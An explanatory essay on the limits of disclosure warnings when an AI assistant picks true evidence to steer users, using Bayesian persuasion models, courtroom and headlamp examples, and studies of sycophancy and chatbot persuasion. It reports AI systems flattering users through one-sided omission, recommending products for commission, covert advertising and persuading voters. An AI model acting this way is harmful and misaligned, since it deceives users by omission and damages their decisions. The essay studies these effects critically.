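# Limits of disclosure warnings when an AI source selects evidence strategically

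## What strategic selection is and what a warning is supposed to do

Strategic selection means choosing which true facts to show someone based on the effect those facts will have. Salespeople, lawyers and lobbyists do it, and so can an AI assistant. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant whether a certain headlamp is any good. Of the twenty owners who reviewed it online, eight are pleased with it and twelve report that it failed within months. The assistant quotes three of the pleased owners word for word and doesn't mention the failures. Every sentence in the answer is true, but the shopper comes away with a false idea of the lamp. The same can happen when more is at stake. An assistant asked about a vaccine can list real side effects but leave out how rare they are and what the disease does to people who catch it.

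The source (economists say "sender") chooses the evidence, and the user (the "receiver") sees it and decides. A disclosure warning is any notice meant to help the user judge the source by stating what the source is, how it may err or what purpose it serves. A user who knows about a possible bias is supposed to give the message less weight, which is called discounting. The shopper may trust the assistant less, but discounting doesn't reveal the seventeen reviews that the assistant left out.

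### Lying, hallucination and framing

Strategic selection can mislead without stating anything false, so an answer that uses it can pass a line-by-line fact-check. Lies and hallucinations both contain a false statement that a fact-checker can find. A liar knows the statement is false, while a language model that hallucinates invents a fact, with or without a purpose.

Framing is harder to distinguish from selection because both can use true statements. Framing changes the wording or tone in which facts appear, while selection changes which facts appear at all. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured framing, uneven coverage and hallucination separately in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* For framing, they compared the tone of a text (positive, negative or neutral) with the tone of an AI summary of it. For uneven coverage, they divided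 the text into thirds and checked whether the summary resembled the opening much more closely than the middle. For hallucination, they asked models to judge a real news item and a falsified version of it, and counted a success only when the model got both right. In practice the categories overlap, since a summary that omits the complaints at the end of a review will usually sound more cheerful as well.

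### How far a message should move a belief

A user's prior is the probability she gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

Suppose the shopper's prior that the headlamp is reliable is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and that 80% of owners are pleased with a reliable lamp and 40% with an unreliable one. One pleased review drawn at random then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2. Three such reviews have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which gives odds of 8 to 1 and a posterior of 89%.

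That calculation is right only if the assistant picked the reviews at random. Suppose instead that it reads all twenty and quotes three pleased owners whenever it can find three. A reliable lamp will almost certainly have that many, and an unreliable one will too with a probability of 99.6%. The likelihood ratio of the same three quotations is now about 1.004, so an informed user, who takes the selection into account, moves only from 50% to 50.1%. A naive user, who treats the quotations as a fair sample, still ends at 89%.

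If the shopper sees all twenty reviews, each of the eight positive ones multiplies the odds that the lamp is reliable by 2, and each of the twelve negative ones multiplies them by 0.2/0.6, or one third. The odds fall to roughly 1 to 2,000. Knowing about the selection lowered her estimate from 89% to 50%, and only the missing reviews could lower it further.

### Why an AI source selects

Training on user approval is the least deliberate cause. Developers train language models to give replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. The result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless of the truth. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers, and its taxonomy includes "selective evidence, or omission of alternatives" that favours the user's leaning, without assuming that the model intends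 this. Selection can be strategic without intention. If training rewards replies for their effect on users, the model includes facts because of that effect.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In a 2025 preprint that put the figure at 50%, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The human responses in these comparisons came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, so they reflect American opinion more than any settled standard of right conduct.

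An exploratory analysis in the preprint found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in a quarrel, and that person's point of view, significantly less often than non-sycophantic ones. This is close to selecting evidence, though endorsing someone's behaviour is not quite the same thing. People who received the sycophantic replies grew surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those replies about 9% higher in quality, and this kind of feedback trains the next model to leave the other person out again. An experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues summarise, tested the effects of validating language and one-sided factual statements separately. Validating language mainly made the chatbot more enjoyable, while one-sided factual statements mainly made attitudes more extreme.

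The company or person deploying an assistant can also tell it to select arguments strategically. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT argue against people's economic misconceptions. Their instructions included "Strategically select your arguments, tone, and style to maximize persuasiveness" and a ban on fabricating evidence. Their purpose was benign, but a retailer or a campaign could give the same instruction.

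Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, measured how persuasive chatbots can be when instructed to persuade. In the *Nature* study, chatbots argued for a candidate in a national election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in the United States a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

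The *Science* study went after the mechanism. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, its preprint, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 percentage points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60, more than storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy they tried. Professionally made video advertisements on policy issues typically manage about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*

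Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. Accuracy fell when models had to supply more claims, from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o. But the false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra one. This is consistent with the idea that many facts on one side persuade people whether or not a few are wrong. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Waldron that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Neither study scored what the chatbots left out, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from omission.

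The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and those in the *Nature* study also knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). Their views shifted despite this warning, but because everyone had it, the results cannot show how much further people would have moved without it. Paid survey participants also don't behave like voters at home, who can close the window or hear the other side. The models have improved since these studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with lay people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

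The remaining motive is payment, the most familiar one from human advisers. A sponsor gains when an assistant mentions its product and leaves out a rival's, even if everything the assistant says is true. In May 2026, AIhub, the site that carried Waldron's article, also reported research suggesting that chatbots could easily be used for covert advertising and that users would probably not notice.

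An AI can produce slanted output without a motive. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the published version of the work on summaries, that AI summaries of reviews and interviews changed the tone of the original in 26.42% of cases and favoured its opening in 10.12%. They then gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for readers of the originals. The published abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is about 31 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%.

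The figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers picked examples with extreme changes of tone, as UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* makes clear, and asked about intentions rather than actual purchases. In the earlier draft by Alessa and colleagues, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would, if anything, discourage buyers. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Still, nobody had asked them to promote the products. A summary has to leave out most of the original, and readers cannot tell from the summary what was left out.

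### Three kinds of warning

An identity label discloses only that the source or its text is AI, as in "You are chatting with an AI." It may lead a user to discount what the assistant says if she already believes that AI is unreliable, but it gives her no information about how the assistant chose its three reviews. The Decoder reported that in one of the sycophancy experiments by Cheng's team, telling participants that a reply came from an AI made no difference.

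A general bias warning goes further: "This assistant can make mistakes, may be biased and may agree with you too readily." The user now has reason to doubt that 8 is the right likelihood ratio for three pleased reviews, but she does not know which number to use instead, or even whether the bias is for or against the lamp. Some researchers see promise in such warnings. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington found that people more familiar with AI models are less susceptible to them. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, she suggests that knowing a bot makes mistakes might be a form of protection.

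A purpose disclosure states what the source is trying to make the user believe or do, and for whom: "The maker of this headlamp pays us for each sale, and we have instructed the assistant to recommend it." From this, the shopper can work out which way the selection is slanted. If she also knows how many reviews the assistant had to choose from, she can do the calculation that gives 50.1%. Few people will do it, and in economic theory even a user who perfectly understands the source's aim can still be steered. Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to need both disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and transparency about the AI's training objectives.

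### Four yardsticks of protection

Whether a warning works depends on its aim, and it could have at least four. It could reduce the message's influence on the user. It could make her confidence match the facts, so that about 70% of the lamps she considers 70% likely to be reliable actually are. It could help her decide better than she would with no advice, or as well as she would with an unbiased source.

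In the headlamp example, suppose that half of all lamps on sale are reliable, that the assistant gives the same kind of answer about nearly every lamp, and that buying is worthwhile only if a lamp has more than a 60% chance of being reliable. Without advice, the shopper puts that chance at 50% and does not buy. If she gets advice with a warning, she may end up anywhere between fully trusting the advice and fully discounting it.

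| What the shopper does | Her confidence in this lamp | Moved less than a naive user? | Confidence matches the facts? | Decides better than with no advice? | Decides as well as with an unbiased source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the three reviews at face value | 89% | No | No | No, she buys | No |
| Discounts them partly | 70% | Yes | No | No, she buys | No |
| Discounts them fully | 50% | Yes | Yes | No, she decides the same | No |
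| Reads all twenty reviews | Under 0.1% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reducing how far a message moves a user's beliefs is not good in itself. In an experiment that measured only how far beliefs moved, the partial discounter's warning would look like a success, because it cut the effect of the message from 39 points to 20. Yet she goes on to buy nearly every lamp the assistant praises, half of which are unreliable, and would have done better not to ask. Full discounting corrects her confidence and saves her from that loss, but it leaves her no better at telling good lamps from bad. Full evidence moves her by 50 points, further than the slanted answer moved the naive user.

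A warning that makes a shopper update less can even harm her. Suppose a different assistant draws its three reviews at random, all three happen to be favourable, and the same warning appears above its answer. The shopper should become 89% confident that the lamp is good and buy it. If the warning keeps her at 50%, she misses out on a lamp that was probably good.

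## Why a user who knows the source's aim can still be steered

An informed shopper could safely ignore the headlamp assistant because it praised nearly every lamp. A shrewder source would give up some sales to keep its praise credible, and economists have worked out how many. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a source can often gain by choosing the evidence, even when the user knows exactly what the source wants and updates her beliefs without error. In their main example, the evidence has no value to the user.

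### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She wants the just verdict and regards the two mistakes as equally bad, so she convicts if she puts the chance of guilt at 50% or more. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of such defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge sees which investigation he chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result truthfully.

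Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is less than 50%. An investigation that always found the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a lopsided test. It should catch every guilty defendant, since each one it missed would cost him a conviction and make a "guilty" result less convincing. Suppose it also comes back "guilty" for an innocent defendant with probability x. Then 0.3 of all defendants are guilty with a guilty result, 0.7x are innocent with a guilty result, and the judge's posterior after a guilty result is

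0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The prosecutor wants x, the share of innocent defendants who get a guilty result, to be as high as possible while keeping the probability that a defendant with a guilty result is guilty at 0.5 or above. That requires 0.7x to be at most 0.3, so he sets x at 3/7, and the other 4/7 of innocent defendants are cleared. The share of all defendants with a guilty result is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

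She reasons correctly. A guilty result has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3, which turns her prior odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. The model assumes that she convicts when the odds are exactly even. If she needed slightly higher odds, the prosecutor would make the test slightly stricter and still win almost as many convictions.

Knowing the prosecutor's motive doesn't help the judge here, because she already knows the test's error rates, and the likelihood ratio is 7/3 whoever ordered the test. Real disclosures of purpose give a user much less information, since they state the source's aim but leave her to guess the error rates.

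### Beliefs have to average out

The prosecutor cannot raise the judge's belief on average. Her belief ends at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, her prior. This holds for any evidence and any user who updates correctly, because a user who expected the evidence to make her more confident on average should already have been more confident.

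The posteriors an investigation can lead to must average to the prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every set of posteriors meeting this condition comes from some investigation. So the prosecutor can work out how best to split the prior of 30% into higher and lower posteriors, instead of searching through every possible investigation.

The prosecutor's payoff can be graphed against the judge's belief. It is 0 for beliefs below 0.5, where she acquits, and 1 from 0.5 upwards, where she convicts. If he splits the prior between two beliefs, his average payoff lies on the straight line joining those two points of the graph. The line from belief 0 (payoff 0) to belief 0.5 (payoff 1) has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, and no other split gives him more. Repeating this for every prior traces out the concave closure, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards,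 like a string pulled tight over the top. In the courtroom example, it equals twice the prior up to 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. The source's gain from persuasion is the gap between the concave closure and the original graph, measured at the prior.

There is no gap if the judge's prior is already 50% or more, because she convicts without evidence and an investigation can only reduce the prosecutor's convictions. There is also no gap if the user responds in proportion to her belief. Suppose the judge set a fine of $100 for each percentage point of her belief in guilt. A prosecutor who wanted large fines would collect $3,000 on average under any investigation, because her belief would still average 30%. He gains in the original case because a verdict, like a purchase or a vote, is all or nothing. Evidence that raises her belief from 30% to 50% wins him a conviction, while evidence that lowers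 it to 0% loses him nothing, since she was going to acquit anyway.

A disclosure that states only which way a source leans doesn't tell a user how informative the source's evidence will be. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who can fund a study to influence a politician who wants the best policy. The lobbyist's ideal is a weighted average of the best policy and a fixed favourite of his own. However extreme his favourite is, he does best to reveal everything if the best policy has more than half the weight, and nothing if it has less than half.

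### What a perfect warning is worth

Counting correct verdicts, rather than convictions, shows how much the judge's knowledge helps her. The figures below are calculated from the numbers in the example.

| Judge and evidence | Convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge, no evidence | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Believes every test is perfect; the test always comes back "guilty" | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
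| Knows the aim and the error rates; the 3/7 test | 60% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Any judge, a fully revealing test | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The naive judge in the second row does so badly because the prosecutor exploits her trust. If he gave her the 3/7 test, she would convict on the same results as the informed judge and be right just as often. But he has no reason to, because a test that always comes back "guilty" wins him every case before a judge who believes it. She is then right only about the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

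Full knowledge raises the judge's accuracy from 30% to 70%, because the prosecutor has to offer a better test to someone who understands tests. Yet she would also be right 70% of the time if she ignored him and acquitted everyone. She now convicts innocent people instead of freeing guilty ones, but she makes just as many mistakes. An honest investigation would have prevented them all. By the measures set out earlier, a perfect warning makes her confidence match the facts and keeps her from doing worse than she would with no advice, but she still decides less well than she would with an unbiased source.

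The tie at 70% arises because the evidence changes many of the judge's verdicts but never makes her strictly better off. She would have acquitted anyway in every case where she acquits, and when the evidence leads her to convict, convicting and acquitting seem equally good to her.

A stricter user gets much more accurate evidence but, by her own standards, still gains nothing from it. Suppose the judge thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt. The prosecutor must now use a test that comes back "guilty" for just 1 in 21 innocent defendants. She convicts a third of all defendants, and about 97% of her verdicts are right. She wrongly convicts one defendant in thirty, and each of those errors counts nine times, for a total harm of 9 × 1/30 = 0.3. Acquitting everyone would do the same harm, because it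 would free the guilty 30%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the judge would benefit from even a little more information after a guilty result, because that result leaves her finely balanced between convicting and acquitting. If she could then run an independent check that is right 60% of the time, she would decide correctly in 60% of the cases with a guilty result and in all the cases where the first test cleared the defendant, or 76% of cases overall. A prosecutor who expected this check would redesign his test, so the improvement might not last.

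### The same result in a shop

In the headlamp example, half of all lamps are reliable, and the shopper buys only if she thinks a lamp is at least 60% likely to be reliable. That threshold is right if, for example, a reliable lamp is worth $4 more to her than it costs and an unreliable one loses her $6. The assistant earns a commission on every sale. It has read all the reviews and knows which lamps are reliable, and it can decide in advance which ones to recommend.

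If the shopper trusts the assistant completely, it recommends every lamp. Out of six typical lamps, she buys three reliable ones and three unreliable ones, gaining $12 and losing $18. A perfect warning would tell her the assistant's aim and how often it recommends unreliable lamps. Even then, the assistant can recommend all the reliable lamps and two thirds of the unreliable ones. A recommended lamp then has a 60% chance of being reliable, which is just enough for her to buy it. If she needs slightly better odds, the assistant can recommend very slightly fewer unreliable lamps. Out of six lamps, she now buys three reliable ones and two unreliable ones, gaining $12 and losing $12, so she is no better off than if she had never asked. An honest assistant would have recommended only the three reliable lamps and left her $12 better off.

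The warning is worth $6 to her. Honest advice would be worth another $12, and the warning gets her none of it.

The warned shopper still buys five lamps out of six because the assistant advises against the sixth. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern when a firm decides how much customers can learn from a test drive or a software trial. The firm does best when the information leaves each customer either sure the product isn't for them or only just willing to buy, and it captures all the benefit of the trade. Their car salesman tells some people not to buy a car, which makes the others more willing to pay for it. So a user can't infer from an assistant's occasional candour that it is on her side.

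In this model, an informed user does no worse on average than she would with no advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if people do lose systematically from persuasion, they may not be fully rational. A warning can therefore help most the users who are least like the model's fully rational judge.

### Can an AI source commit to a rule?

The 60% result assumes commitment, which means that the source fixes its rule for producing and reporting evidence in advance and cannot depart from it. But when a test clears a defendant, the prosecutor would rather shelve the result and try again. Suppose he secretly runs the 3/7 test twice and reports a guilty result if either run produces one. An innocent defendant now avoids a guilty result only if both runs clear him, which has a probability of 4/7 × 4/7, or about 33%. A judge who suspected this would put the chance of guilt after a guilty result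 at 39% and acquit.

Little (2023) proves in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that a source cannot persuade if it always wants more of the same action and can freely send any message. If some message worked, the source would send it every time, so it would carry no information. Little describes five conditions that can make persuasion possible: messages that are easier to send when the news is good, shared interests, facts that the user can check (which may also let her infer something from silence), concern for reputation, and commitment. He doubts that commitment explains much of what happens in election campaigns, partisan media or lobbying, and regards the insights of models that rely on it as mainly technical.

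An AI assistant's fixed weights amount to commitment only if something also holds the operator's instructions fixed or makes changes to them visible. The assistant does look like a better candidate for commitment than a politician, because one model answers a great many people and a researcher can ask it about a thousand products and count how often it recommends bad ones. That resembles a school's published grading policy or a clinical trial registered before it starts, both of which Kamenica and Gentzkow give as real cases of commitment. But the operator also gives the assistant instructions that the user doesn't see and can rewrite them overnight, so an error rate measured on Monday may be wrong by Tuesday. A user who sees one answer can't tell whether the instructions have changed.

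A source that can't commit can sometimes steer an informed user as effectively as one that can. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication gives the source a higher expected payoff than commitment does. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) models a source without commitment that designs and runs its tests in private, then shows the user whichever results it likes. She can verify those results and knows there may be others, but she doesn't know how many tests the source could run. Even so, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning) in which the source does exactly as well as with full commitment.

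The prosecutor can use a stricter test and repeat it. Suppose everyone knows that he can run two tests. He picks one that catches every guilty defendant and clears about 76% of innocent ones. The probability that both runs clear an innocent defendant is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 4/7, which brings him back to the original error rate. The judge assumes that he is hiding any result that favours the defendant and correctly allows for this, but still convicts 60% of defendants.

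Arieli and Stewart give an example in which half of all products are good and the buyer needs to be 75% sure that a product is good before buying. A source with commitment makes a sale two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that after each test, the source has a 50% chance of being able to run another. It chooses a test that every good product and 20% of bad ones pass. Taken at face value, a pass means an 83% chance that the product is good. An informed buyer correctly lowers this to 75% to account for hidden failures, but she still buys because the source chose the test with her discount in mind. The source again makes a sale two thirds of the time.

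An assistant is in a similar position when it runs an unknown number of web searches and quotes, with links, the results that serve its aim. The user can check the quotations but cannot see the searches.

The result requires that the evidence be verifiable and that the source always be able to run at least one test. The user must also be able to respond reasonably to unexpected evidence in a way that leaves the source no better off than it would otherwise be. This last condition always holds if the source wants the same action in every case. Arieli and Stewart prove that a source that sometimes has no test to run, and so no evidence to show, can match the commitment payoff only if this happens rarely enough, and the limit depends on the case. In the courtroom example the limit is zero, because the prosecutor's 60% depends on convicting every guilty defendant, and some will go free if he sometimes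 has no evidence. The theorem doesn't establish how far below 60% he falls. It also concerns the source's best equilibrium, and there may be others. Arieli and Stewart review several models without commitment in which the source typically gets less, including ones where the user can't verify what it tells her.

Whether AI providers can commit therefore matters less than it first seems. A user who can check an assistant's evidence may still be steered even if the provider can't commit. If she can't check anything and the assistant is always trying to make the sale, she stops listening, as in Little's result, and is no better off than without advice.

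### Users who give evidence too little weight

Unlike the judge, many real users give new evidence less weight than it deserves, especially when it comes from an algorithm, and a bias warning may make them discount it further. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models such a user as someone who stops partway between her prior and the correct posterior. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how far she moves. At 0 she ignores the evidence, at one half she moves half as far as she should, and at 1 she updates correctly.

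If that last user were the judge in the courtroom example, she would start with a 30% belief in the defendant's guilt and convict at 50%. Because she updates too little, a guilty result must justify a posterior of 70% before she convicts. If the prosecutor knows this, he has to choose a stricter test, which gives her better evidence. By the formulas of Pan and colleagues, she then convicts 43% of defendants and reaches the right verdict 87% of the time, compared with 70% for the judge who updates perfectly.

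Stubbornness helps the user only if the source knows about it and can respond. The prosecutor adapts to the judge, but the assistant in the headlamp example gave the same slanted answer however much the shopper discounted it, so partial discounting left her buying bad lamps. If the prosecutor wrongly thinks the judge updates correctly, he uses the 3/7 test, her belief reaches only 40%, and she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the weight she gives the evidence is below 2/7, even proof of guilt won't persuade her to convict, and she is right 70% of the time whatever he does. Pan and colleagues also give an example with three possible actions in which the user does worse when the source knows her bias.

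A source can learn a user's weight from her choices. In the method that Pan and colleagues propose, the source starts with strong evidence and weakens it in steps until the user declines, then returns to the last level that worked and continues in finer steps. It starts strong because evidence that is stronger than necessary only slightly reduces the source's gain, while evidence that is too weak loses the sale. The source's total loss, compared with a source that knew the weight from the start, grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so squaring the number of rounds adds only a constant amount. Extra scepticism may get a regular customer better evidence, but the source will soon learn the weakest evidence she will accept. This is a theorem about users whose weight never changes, and nobody has yet shown that it describes people who use chatbots.

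Pan and colleagues prove that users who underreact to evidence never do worse on average with persuasion than without it. The guarantee doesn't cover users who overreact, such as the judge who assumed every test was perfect, whose accuracy fell from 70% to 30%.

### Moving the user's starting point

So far the user has started from an accurate prior, but framing can change her prior. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) defines a framing as a message that the source chooses before it knows the facts of the case, such as a slogan for a whole product line. The framing shifts the user's prior, and she then updates correctly on the evidence that follows.

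A tiny shift in the judge's prior belief can change her verdict. In the paper's version of the courtroom example, 33% of defendants are guilty, and a fixed test returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones (the printed example mistakenly reverses the two groups). After a guilty result, the judge believes there is a 49.6% chance that the defendant is guilty, so she acquits. If the prosecutor's choice of words raises her prior from 33% to 33.3%, the same result brings her belief to 50%, which is enough to convict, and the conviction rate rises from zero to about 66%.

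The jump looks smaller if the prosecutor can also choose the test. With a prior of 33%, the best test gets him convictions in 66% of cases without any framing, since the concave closure is twice the prior. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the source designs both the framing and the evidence, its payoff changes smoothly with the user's prior. A small push therefore matters most to a source that cannot change its evidence.

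Larger shifts in the judge's prior undo the protection that her knowledge gave her. If clever wording moved her prior from the true 30% to 50%, she would convict everyone without seeing any evidence and be right 30% of the time, just like the naive judge. Even knowing the test's error rates perfectly wouldn't prevent this, because the error would be in her prior. A warning that an assistant selects its evidence gives her no reason to correct that prior.

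Dütting and colleagues also had language models write framings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each rewrote the outdoor brand Patagonia's text for its jackets over several rounds, adapting it for a fictional brand aimed at fashion-conscious buyers. After each round, GPT-5.2 estimated what such buyers would believe, a solver found the best discount scheme for those beliefs, and a language model scored the text for truthfulness. The rewritten texts scored higher than the original. A check with 55 people found that GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to human judgements, but the check covered only Patagonia's original text. The study therefore shows that a company can automate the search for a favourable framing, but not that the winning texts would change what anyone buys.

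### Language models as strategic persuaders

A language model might learn something close to the best rule from practice, and the theory doesn't require it to derive the rule by algebra. Cheng and You (2025) tested whether models can learn this way in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They had one model argue for each of 475 claims from collections of human debates, while another, the small Llama-3.1-8B, gave its stance on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

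| Persuading model | Average gain after one message | Average gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The stronger models gained more, and most of the gain came from responding over several rounds. When Cheng and You asked a model to classify the persuaders' tactics, evidence was among the most common. They also trained a model with only 3 billion parameters by rewarding it whenever the other model's stance moved toward the position it was arguing for. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also improved against two other models it had not trained against. These persuaders date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far more capable.

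The results are weaker evidence of strategic selection than the title suggests. In the theory, a source can make a user act more often but can't raise her belief on average. A stance on a seven-point scale is close to a direct report of belief, so a steady average gain suggests that the listening models were too trusting. The gain also varied with the listener, which supports the same explanation. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the conversations and found that the listening model's stance moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts, but they were judging a model's reactions rather than being persuaded themselves. A closer test of the theory would involve telling human users the source's aim and error rates, letting the source choose its evidence with that in mind,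 and comparing their decisions with those of people who had no advice.

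## When silence gives the source away

The prosecutor could steer an informed judge because he chose what to find out. Many sources don't have that freedom. A seller usually already knows how good his product is, and the buyer knows that he knows. If he can also prove it, she can learn something from his silence. This is the strongest theoretical case for warnings, because a sceptical user can force the source to disclose the missing evidence.

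### How unravelling works

Suppose an independent laboratory gives every headlamp a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and all five scores are equally common. An assistant that earns a commission has access to each lamp's score. It can show the shopper the laboratory's certificate or withhold it, but it can't forge one. Its goal is to make her estimate of the score as high as possible.

If assistants never showed certificates, her best estimate for any lamp would be the average, 3. An assistant with a 5 would then gain by showing its certificate. Once every assistant with a 5 does this, the remaining lamps score between 1 and 4, and her estimate for them falls to 2.5. An assistant with a 4 then gains by showing its certificate too, and so on down the scale.

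| Scores still undisclosed | Shopper's estimate after silence | Next score to come out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with the assistant disclosing every score above 1 and the shopper correctly treating silence as a 1. The steps don't need to happen one after another in a real market, since a shopper and an assistant who both think the argument through will reach the last row the first time they meet.

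Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller labels the box "at least six", they conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. Grossman's seller is a monopolist offering a new product to people who have never dealt with him and never will again, so the argument does not depend on competition or reputation. On this reasoning, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds little to a law against lying.

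*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman with many facts, who may omit any of them or be vague but may not say anything false. The proof uses the rule that if a buyer reasons correctly, her estimates average out to the truth. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he holds something back only if the buyer will then think at least as well of the product as she would if she knew it all. Her estimate is therefore never too low. If it were sometimes too high, it would be too high on average, which would break the rule. So her estimate must be right every time.

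This depends on buyers having what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". If shoppers took silence to mean an average lamp, assistants would hide every 1 and 2. A warning that made all shoppers sceptical, even without mentioning any particular lamp, would lead assistants to disclose the 2s, and shoppers would then infer that silence meant a 1.

Such a warning could even protect people who ignored it, if the assistant had to treat all shoppers alike. Suppose some shoppers still assume a lamp scores 3 when the assistant is silent, while the rest have worked out that it scores 1 or 2 and estimate 1.5. Once more than two thirds of shoppers are sceptical, the average estimate after silence drops below 2, and an assistant with a lamp that scores 2 does better to show everyone the certificate. But a chatbot talks to each shopper separately, so it can show the certificate only to those who ask hard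 questions.

### What the user has to know

Unravelling works only if the user can check what the source shows her. She must also know what evidence exists, that the source has it, and which conclusion the source favours, and she must draw the full inference from its silence. All of these conditions are in doubt when the source is an AI assistant.

Checking is the easiest condition to meet, at least for what the assistant does show. But Milgrom points out that his model also requires the buyer to be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", so that she notices when the salesman is holding something back. That is simple with a single certificate, but she has no way to tell when the evidence comes from web searches she can't see.

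An assistant can't pass on everything, because nobody would read it all. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those he reported. She isn't fooled, but she still doesn't see the other facts, and how far she should lower her estimate depends on how many facts he had to choose from. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure can survive disclosure costs as long as no source would rather pass for the worst type than bear the cost of revealing what it has. An assistant with a 2 would accept a cost worth up to one point of the shopper's estimate to avoid passing for a 1, but it might withhold the 2 if a longer answer would make her close the window and lose it the sale.

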